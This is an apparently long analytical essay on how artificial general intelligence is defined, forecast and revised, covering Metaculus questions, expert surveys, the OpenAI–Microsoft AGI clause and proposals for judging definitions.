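GPT-4.5 fooled its interrogators in five-minute chats, but *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes a much harder contest. In the 2018 finals, four judges each questioned four programs and four humans, one pair at a time, for 25 minutes a round. Each program faced 100 minutes of expert questioning and had to fool half the judges to win silver. Metaculus's administrators have clarified that they require an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts show that Loebner judges asked the programs Winograd questions.

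The word "reliably" adds another difficulty. If a program imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, each of the four judges has a one-in-two chance of picking it as the human. The chance that at least two do is 1 − (1 + 4)/16, or 69%, so the program would still miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests.

A judge can identify a commercial chatbot by asking for instructions for making a chemical weapon and recognising the polite refusal. Someone would have to build a version that answers as a person would, and a company with a capable enough model may see no reason to do so.

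A Google model trained specifically on such tasks met the Winograd threshold, scoring over 96% on Winogrande in 2022. GPT-3 had fallen short, with just under 90% on the original set and about 78% on Winogrande. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. It is unclear whether GPT-4 met the limit of ten exams, because OpenAI has not published its training data and old SAT papers are widely available online.

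The Atari criterion limits how long a system can take to learn the game, while most definitions of AGI leave out learning speed. The limit of a hundred hours is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. DQN scored nothing on the game after nine times as much play, because the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. In 2018, an OpenAI agent that got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens found nearly all the rooms, but it needed over a billion frames, or more than 4,600 hours.

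GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that a 2026 model could do much better, although *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precise timing, which turn-based games don't. The criterion doesn't specify whether reading walkthroughs of the game in pretraining counts toward a model's 100 hours.

### Four tests, one system

Another flaw in Mollick's count is that it combines three models. Metaculus requires a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on one test and describe what it is doing in another. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs behind one menu.

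The AGI Society makes the same distinction about the claims for GPT-6 Astra. Within days of those claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and that Astra only formalised and checked it. In the AGI Society's table of proposed tests, the entry for Astra on Turing's game likewise uses evidence from earlier GPT models.

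As with ability profiles, meeting all the criteria is harder than meeting any one of them. A system with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four criteria has a 41% chance of meeting them all.

A single current model can probably answer the Winograd and SAT questions easily. But there is no evidence of one model taking all four tests, and one of the tests can no longer be held in its original form, because the Loebner Prize last used judges in 2018 and ended after a 2019 edition without them.

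Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on a contest that had already ended when the question opened in September. Metaculus closed the question about a month later as "ambiguous". The weakly general question can still be resolved because it accepts any test of the same type, but someone has to organise such a test and someone has to rule that it is similar enough.

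A forecast on the question therefore depends partly on when someone will run the test. Suppose a model could already meet all four criteria, and each year there is a 30% chance that someone stages a suitable contest. The chance that nobody has done so after two years is 0.7², or 49%. A well-informed forecaster would put the median about two years away, even if AI did not improve.

### The general AI question

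*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a higher bar, because its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans" rather than for typical graduates.

| Criterion | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | Not met by GPT-4.5's five-minute text chats |
| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8-scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No well-known demonstration, and probably the last to be met |
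| Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (MMLU), which covers 57 subjects | Met by language models since 2024 |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS, with one attempt at each | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report this score any more |

The wording of the exam criterion has changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question, requires a 90% average and at least 75% in *every* subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which has the Metaculus text as saved in March 2026, includes only the 90% average.

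The deleted clause could have blocked a system because of errors in the exam itself. Gema and colleagues checked the exam in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, including wrong answers in the key, so a system that knew virology perfectly might have scored below 75%. The Manifold market is meant to use the same criteria as Metaculus, but its page still shows the old clause. A system that averages 92% but gets 60% in virology would meet the exam requirement on Metaculus and fail the one shown on Manifold.

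Barnett's question must also have been reworded earlier, because it opened in August 2020 and uses the Hendrycks exam, which came out that September, and APPS, which came out in 2021. Forecasts from the question's first week and from 2026 therefore answer different questions, although they appear on the same graph.

Any of three events can settle it:

- a direct demonstration that one system meets all four criteria
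- a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet them
- a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses

The second option is practical because nobody has to run the model-car test, but it relies on the word of a company that may profit from the answer. The company must at least address the criteria in its statement. Greg Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived did not mention them, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in November 2026. Whoever settles the question backdates the answer to the day the developers first described the system in public, so a committee could decide in 2029 that a system from 2027 had qualified.

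People also disagree about whether a system that met the criteria would count as AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling such a system AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the number is weak evidence, but the worry that the criteria are too weak is reasonable. Every task except the model car is over within a couple of hours, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a project for a month. A system that could do all office work might also fail the criteria because it lacked a robot arm.

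Some questions avoid such arguments by asking what people say about a system instead of what it can do. Metaculus easily resolved a question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release (it didn't), but the answer is about the company's publicity, not the model's abilities.

### What the changing medians measure

Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. No system had qualified by the end of that month. The median was August 2027 by October 2025 and June 2028 by about June 2026. Later in 2026 it moved earlier, to September 2027.

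The median date for general AI, by contrast, moved steadily earlier. In October 2025 it was October 2033, in March 2026 it was September 2032, and in November it was 15 April 2030.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast for the easier target moved ten months later, while the median for the harder one moved earlier. If both tracked only how fast AI was improving, they should have moved in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that the easier target depends on an obsolete test. Forecasters could become more optimistic about AI while becoming less confident that anybody would stage a Loebner-style contest and get Metaculus to accept it. Some may also ignore the criteria for general AI and forecast their own idea of AGI, which would make the median for that question more responsive to news.

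The forecasters have changed as well. According to The Decoder's article, about 20 people forecast weakly general AI at first and 747 did later. By 2026 the number was about 1,800. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individuals, because an aggregate can move when different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

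A flaw in one question can distort others that depend on it. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in the second half of 2026 the median forecast was 28.1. If the count starts when a system officially meets the criteria for weak AGI, a two-year delay in arranging a Turing test would remove most of that gap from the count. The move to superintelligence would then look sudden only because the start was recorded late.

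### Two questions from AI Impacts

Survey results depend on wording as much as forecasting questions do, even though nobody has to decide how a survey question resolves. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about long-term progress since 2016. For its October 2023 survey, it invited people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% responded, giving a sample of 2,778.

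Some respondents forecast *high-level machine intelligence*, defined in the survey as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Others forecast *full automation of labour*. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation arrives when this is true of every occupation.

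Both definitions concern what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt, and both exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, as Aguilera Briones notes, even though the two sound like nearly the same event.

The order is as strange as the size of the gap. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year *t*, it follows that

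P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by *t*).

Full automation should therefore have the same median or an earlier one, but the survey's median for it was 69 years later. Full automation also had the later median in the 2016 survey (2138, compared with 2061) and the 2022 survey (2164, compared with 2060).

AI Impacts put the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, so the gap doesn't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment means the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, so almost all of the gap must come from how AI Impacts asked the questions.

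Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, said they did not know the cause but offered several possibilities. One is that earlier questions influenced the final answers. People who forecast full automation first gave dates for particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had to name one that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult job in mind when they reached the main question. People who forecast high-level machine intelligence had no such prompt, and "every task" may have made them think of the kind of task used in benchmarks.

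A second possibility is that an occupation is more than a list of tasks. A head teacher writes reports, plans timetables and talks to parents, but also has to notice which of these matters today and take responsibility for the result. Someone who includes this in "occupation" but not in "every task" can give a later date for full automation without contradiction. An objection is that noticing what matters is also a task. The survey's wording left this open, so respondents had to decide for themselves.

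The third explanation is a difference in the instructions. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence told people to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, so anyone who expects a serious war or a long ban on AI research would give an earlier date for that question. This must account for some of the gap, but respondents would need to be extremely pessimistic about the century for it to explain all 69 years.

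The first explanation seems the strongest, but the survey can't test it directly because the definition, the earlier questions and the instructions all changed at once. A better test would vary only one of them.

AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and others for the probability by a given year. The second form consistently produces later dates. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published median is the year in which the average reaches 50%. A date as distant as 2116 depends partly on how the curves continue beyond the years that people considered.

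### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A newer survey specifies much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

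- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

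People often quote these dates without the assumption. For someone who gave exactly the experts' median answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so that person's unconditional median is around 2057.

The definition specifies the percentile, the share of tasks and the price. It is strict about breadth, because a single occupation in which machines fall short would delay AGI, even if they outperform nearly all professionals in the rest. A footnote in the same report instead describes the milestone as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is a much higher standard than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks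 could leave out whole occupations.

The panel also judges whether such a system exists, so strictly the experts are forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that it does. This avoids having to test the system in thousands of occupations, but the experts must also predict how long the panel will take to agree. If the system arrives in 2040 and most panellists accept it only in 2043, the correct answer is 2043.

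Questions that ask people to predict a panel's own later view are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report on the LEAP panel after an error involving one such question.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts a series of milestones instead of relying on a single definition of AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the *Automated Coder*, as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI.

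This is an economic definition, but of an unusual kind. Let *f*(*H*, *A*) be the value of the code that the company produces with its engineers *H* and its AI *A*. The company has an Automated Coder when

*f*(0, *A*) > *f*(*H*, 0).

The definition is met when the AI without the engineers produces more value than the engineers without AI. The engineers may still be very useful, because *f*(0, *A*) can be much smaller than *f*(*H*, *A*). Suppose the engineers alone produce 100 units of value a month, the AI alone produces 150, and the two together produce 400. The company meets the definition, yet firing the engineers would cut its output from 400 units to 150. No sensible company would fire its engineers as a test, so outsiders have to infer whether the definition is met.

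A later milestone in the project's series is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's footnote than to its main definition. The Automated Coder covers one occupation at one company, so it can arrive long before AI outperforms lawyers and accountants. It matters in the project's forecasts because automated coding speeds up AI research, which brings the later milestones closer. Someone who doubts this acceleration could accept the project's date for the Automated Coder and still expect the later milestones to take decades more.

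### Separating wording from disagreement

The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Milestone | What the system must do | Physical work? | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four tests | One robot task | April 2030 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2116 |
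| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, above the 90th percentile | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

Holding either the wording or the people constant can show why two forecasts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question at the same time, so the three-year gap between their forecasts reflects different beliefs, or chance in who took part. The AI Impacts respondents came from one pool but answered different questions, so the 69-year gap between their forecasts comes from the questions.

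A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than any worker would easily reach the institute's thresholds for quality and cost. High-level machine intelligence should therefore come no earlier than the institute's milestone, unless selling the system and persuading the panel delay that milestone. But the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence is three years earlier, even though AI Impacts asked in 2023, before much of the recent progress. Because the difficulty of the two milestones cannot explain this gap, it must come from the samples, the assumptions and the framing.

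The 20-year gap between Metaculus's 2030 and the institute's 2050 is partly due to timing. The panel answered in the spring of 2026, and the Metaculus median date became about two and a half years earlier between March and November. The gap would be wider if the institute's date didn't assume that AGI comes this century. The rest of the gap comes from some mixture of different forecasters and different targets, and nobody can separate these two effects until the same people forecast both targets.

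A follow-up question would separate the two: if a system passes Metaculus's four tests in 2030, when will AI outperform leading professionals in every office job? If one forecaster answers 2032 and another 2050, they disagree about the world, specifically about how well success on short tests carries over to real work.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ crucially in how much they think benchmark progress shows about AGI. The median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, about 20 years before they expected AGI.

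Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. This is a reason to move both groups' AGI dates earlier, but it is weaker evidence about how long AI will take to get from strong benchmark scores to doing every occupation.

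Forecasts grouped under one definition of AGI may still rely on different ones, which makes them hard to compare. FutureSearch tracks several forecasters under a shared definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admits that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". A five-year gap between two people on the chart may therefore reflect only what each means by AGI. Changes in one person's forecast are still informative if that person keeps the same definition.

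## How definitions are revised, and by whom

People revise definitions of AGI for good reasons, such as an arithmetical error or an obsolete test, and for bad ones, such as a verdict they dislike. There are three main kinds of revision:

- A *clarification* makes the wording more exact and leaves every clear verdict as it was.
- A *threshold change* keeps the measurement but moves the pass mark.
- A *replacement* measures something else under the same name.

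Suppose a definition requires a system to remember a list of words for two days better than half of all adults do. Adding that "adults" means people aged 18 or over is a clarification. Requiring the system to beat 90% of adults is a threshold change. Asking instead whether the system can earn a salary is a replacement.

Earlier cases fit the same scheme. Removing the minimum score for every exam subject from Metaculus's general AI question changed a threshold, while the ARC Prize Foundation replaced what it measured when it moved from grid puzzles to games.

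People can present a change to a definition's threshold as a clarification. Applying the old and new definitions to the same systems is one way to check this. If the new definition changes a result that was clear under the old one, the revision did more than clarify.

### How GPT-5 lost a percentage point

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 58% in an early version of *A Definition of AGI* and at 57% in a later one. Only one of the ten component scores changed: working memory, which fell from 5% to 4%.

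The early version contradicts itself on GPT-5's working memory score. Its summary table gives 5%, but the detailed table a few pages later gives two points for text, none for sound, one for vision and one for combining the senses, which makes four. The later version uses the correct sum. Neither GPT-5 nor the definition had changed, so this was a correction rather than one of the three kinds of revision. It still changed the number in the abstract, which is the one people quote, and Fourati had already used the old scores.

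Hendrycks and colleagues also made a change to *A Definition of AGI* that could have mattered more. The early version describes general knowledge as what is familiar to "most members of society", while the later version uses "most well-educated people". Taken literally, this raises the threshold, because well-educated people know things that most of society does not.

In practice, the change is a clarification. The general-knowledge scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not change between versions, and the new phrase matches the paper's overall standard of a well-educated adult. It also fits the sample questions better, since one asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which few members of society could give. The change is incomplete because another description of general knowledge in the later version still refers to what "most adults" have encountered.

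### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) found that, as of April 2026, this wording had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI's leaders, however, have moved away from it in their statements.

Scientific American reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a different goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

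This replaces a broad target with a narrower one, since research is only one kind of valuable work. It also postpones the definition until after the result, so a company that decides in 2028 what counts as an autonomous researcher can choose a description that fits what it has built.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) adds that he associated the start of the "AGI era" with computer use, the ability to operate a computer as a person does. This is a single, very useful skill, but a system could have it and still do most jobs worse than people.

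The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Unlike the charter's definition, this one does not mention autonomy, and it refers to being smart rather than doing work. A program that gave better advice than any lawyer but could not run a case from start to finish might meet this definition and fail the charter's.

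In November 2026, people shared a video clip in which Altman supposedly announced that OpenAI had achieved AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, explains that the clip left out the context. An interviewer had asked whether OpenAI's AI could already improve itself. Altman replied that it was hard to draw a clear line, as with AGI, which did not suddenly come into existence from one day to the next. He added that OpenAI's AI was "absolutely not" designing its successors without human supervision.

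Altman is probably right that AI improves gradually, but AGI can still be defined. Countries set a voting age even though children grow up gradually. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" similarly divides gradual progress in AI into stages.

### The clause in the Microsoft agreements

For several years, the meaning of AGI affected how much money OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to Aguilera Briones, public reports indicate that OpenAI could decide when AGI had arrived.

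The charter's definition is a poor basis for such a contract, because lawyers could argue for years about what "most economically valuable work" means. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion.

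This replaced the charter's measure with profit, which depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. A program that only designed drugs might be able to earn $100 billion, while a system with every human ability might not if several rivals sold equally good systems cheaply. The threshold therefore doesn't measure general intelligence. It makes more sense as a contract term, since it stopped OpenAI from cutting off its investors before it was able to pay them in full. Even as a measure of money it is vague, because "ability to generate" profits is a forecast.

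In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Several rights and payments depended on AGI:

- Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI could offer programmers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
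- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They would last through 2032 and include models developed after it.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. An outside panel was better than letting OpenAI decide alone. But the announcement did not name the experts, describe how the companies would choose them or give the definition they would apply, so the public could not have checked the panel's verdict.

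In a joint statement on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether AGI had arrived had not changed. Again, they did not reveal the definition.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

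The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported its removal as a fact. In September, reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He confirmed that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Neither company has said what happened to the expert panel or to the condition on research methods.

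If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, the panel would have had to check the declaration, and a confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments. By September, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, no panel had to check the claim and no payments depended on it. His remarks are therefore weaker evidence for the claims about Astra than a verified declaration would have been, though this doesn't show that he was insincere or that the companies dropped the clause to allow such remarks.

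### A new name with the old definition

Governments can also replace a term without changing its definition. On 29 September 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the legal definition of AI stayed the same.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Under the order, agencies use almost the same word for every system the law already counted as AI, including a simple program that sorts job applications. The order changed the wording without changing any system's capabilities or any legal threshold.

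The order shows the risk of relying on official language. If a forecasting question asks whether a federal agency will say that it uses superintelligence by 2027, a careless resolver could settle it as "yes" because of the renaming alone. A question that describes the required abilities avoids this problem.

### Do critics move the goalposts?

Supporters of AI often complain that critics move the goalposts. On this account, critics say that a machine would need intelligence to win at chess, pass an exam or hold a conversation, but once a machine does so, they decide the task never required intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar complaint in its introduction, calling AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

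The charge is partly fair. If critics can raise the standard after every success, no result could ever satisfy them, and we learn nothing about machines when they deny that AGI exists.

But people have made definitions easier to meet as well as harder. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could tell jokes and understand Shakespeare, but also grease a car and get into a fight. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Most current definitions no longer require such physical tasks, which robots proved bad at.

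Critics can reply that a test they once accepted turned out to be a poor *proxy*, or indirect sign, of the ability that mattered. Melanie Mitchell makes this argument about exams such as the SAT and the bar exam. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things a lawyer needs to do, but a machine with the same score may not be able to, since it may have reproduced its training data.

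A simple calculation shows how far this reply can go. Suppose a critic gives a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent. Suppose also that every generally intelligent system would pass a certain test, and that half of all other systems would pass it by some shortcut. If the system fails, the chance falls to zero. If it passes, the chance becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

The critic can therefore fairly treat a failure as decisive and a pass as weak evidence, but can't stay at 10% after a pass. Staying there would mean that systems without general intelligence are just as likely to pass as those with it, in which case a failure wouldn't have counted against the system either. Anyone who cited machines' failures on a test as evidence that they lack general intelligence has to count a pass as some evidence that they have it.

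Weak evidence also adds up. After four such passes, the chance would be 64% if the shortcuts were independent, but they often aren't, because a system that has memorised one public test has probably memorised others.

The reply about proxies is most convincing when critics can point to something the system still gets wrong. For example, a system might pass a written chemistry exam but fail when an examiner rewords the questions. Without such a failure, "it was only a proxy" is an excuse that critics could use for any test.

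### The argument that AGI has arrived

The best-known academic case that AGI already exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. They argue that general intelligence means enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and that the right standard is an individual person.

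From this they conclude that several common requirements are too strict. An AGI need not be perfect, because people make mistakes, or able to do everything, because nobody can. It also need not resemble a human mind or outperform the best people in every field, which would be superintelligence. They also cite a wide range of results, including GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, and argue that together these are as good as the evidence we rely on when we credit other people with general intelligence.

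The argument about individual people is strong because most people would fail a standard that required them to be above the median on each of ten abilities. A definition of human-level ability therefore has to tolerate weaknesses. Citing many results is also better than relying on one test, since a single shortcut is unlikely to explain them all.

The main disagreement is over which weaknesses to tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult across a whole profile of abilities, so GPT-5, which scores zero for long-term memory storage, fails however well it does elsewhere. Chen and colleagues can answer that a person with amnesia is still intelligent. People who follow Chollet disagree with Chen and colleagues for a different reason, which is that they define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Chen and colleagues think inefficient learning concerns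 how a system got its abilities, not whether it has them.

Mitchell's doubt about exams concerns the evidence, so it applies under any definition. New mathematical proofs and the results on ARC-AGI-3's private games have made that doubt less persuasive in 2026 than in 2024, at least for reasoning, but they don't affect the objection about memory.

Aguilera Briones observes that when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, the two sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Much of the dispute over the *Nature* argument is similar. Because they use different definitions, Chen and colleagues can be right that current systems are generally intelligent even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the systems they tested were not AGI.

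### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge definitions before anyone uses them to judge machines. The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- *Operationalizability*: could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
- *Generality*: does the definition require breadth across different fields, so that nobody can choose favourable tasks afterwards?
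- *Explicitness on autonomy*: does it state whether a system must act on its own initiative or may simply respond to prompts?
- *Reference standard*: does it specify the humans or other standard for comparison?
- *Procedural stability*: does the same rule give comparable results over time, with a record of any changes?

The framework has no total score because a total would hide where a definition is weak. The table gives the ratings for one example of each type of definition.

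| Type, and the example rated | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite example) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (DeepMind's Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
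| Learning efficiency (Chollet and ARC-AGI-2) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No definition is rated high on stability, so none is rated high on every criterion. ARC-AGI is marked down on stability because scores on its first and second versions are not comparable. The definitions that make it easiest to claim AGI has arrived have the lowest ratings.

A separate audit of who controls each definition records who wrote it, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones does not rate the answers, since a company's financial interest doesn't make its definition false.

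Definitions with similar ratings have quite different records in the audit. OpenAI wrote its charter, has a financial interest in both early and late verdicts, and appointed nobody to certify them. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems with its own tests, but most of them are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which the paper can't revise. ARC Prize is a nonprofit with public versions and disclosed prizes, but it designs the tasks itself.

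Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that regulate or buy AI according to definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries account for about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive only 1.12% of investment in AI. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it no longer suited them, but a government that had copied the same definition into law would have had no say in the renegotiation. Aguilera Briones concludes that each country should be able to examine, dispute and refuse changes to the definitions it adopts, not that each needs its own.

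Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree. Some ratings are open to challenge. For example, *A Definition of AGI* is rated highly for operationalizability, although two graders can reach different totals, and for its reference standard, although its rules mix several human standards.

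The low ratings for task performance are even weaker evidence, because Aguilera Briones assembled that example from common phrases and no single author proposed it. Chen and colleagues could write a careful performance definition, with a fixed list of tasks and a named group of people, that would get much higher ratings.

The criteria also suit one purpose, settling public claims about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones accepts that other purposes would need other criteria. A regulator who wants an early warning, for example, may prefer a definition that sometimes triggers too soon. The audit is probably the more durable half of the proposal, because its questions have factual answers that two people can check.

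### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would rather stop using "AGI" than improve its definition. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of agreement and presents choices about values as if they were technical. They want researchers to name specific goals and to include more people in choosing them.

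Aguilera Briones connects this view with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an *essentially contested concept*, a term such as "democracy" that people use to praise as well as describe. People who disagree about what deserves the praise will keep disagreeing about the term, whatever the evidence. "Intelligence" is at least partly such a term, because further test results can't settle whether memory matters more than mathematics.

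Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no threshold of ability would suddenly change AI's effects on the world, because businesses take years to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. Employers, regulators and safety researchers therefore could not learn what to do next from a company's announcement of AGI.

The events of September 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Brockman and Huang announced AGI, but their announcements contained no new instructions for anyone. People making decisions about Astra had to look at its particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Safety work can also proceed without the term. Aguilera Briones points out that researchers can study whether a model deceives its users without deciding whether it is AGI.

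Dropping the term "AGI" would leave two problems. Company charters, surveys and government strategies already use it, so somebody still has to interpret it there. The replacements also need definitions. Until OpenAI states what Altman's "autonomous AI researcher" must do, how well and with how much help, the phrase is no easier to test than AGI, even though it sounds more specific.

The argument is strongest for laws and contracts. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. A lawmaker worried about cyberattacks can instead write a rule based on a system's measured ability to carry them out. That rule would need revising too, but people could argue about cyberattacks rather than the nature of intelligence. A single general term remains useful for questions about breadth, such as whether one system could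 replace most office workers, if the person using the term defines it.

### A test for a fair revision

Aguilera Briones's stability criterion and audit suggest most of what a fair revision requires. The other cases add that corrections need different treatment from new standards, and that a reason for a revision should not depend on who passed. One can put this as five questions:

1. Can the public read both the old and the new wording, with the date of the change and the reason for it?
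2. Do old results remain interpretable, either because someone has scored the same systems both ways or because the new version has its own name?
3. Does a new standard apply only to future claims? A correction of an error should apply to past results as well.
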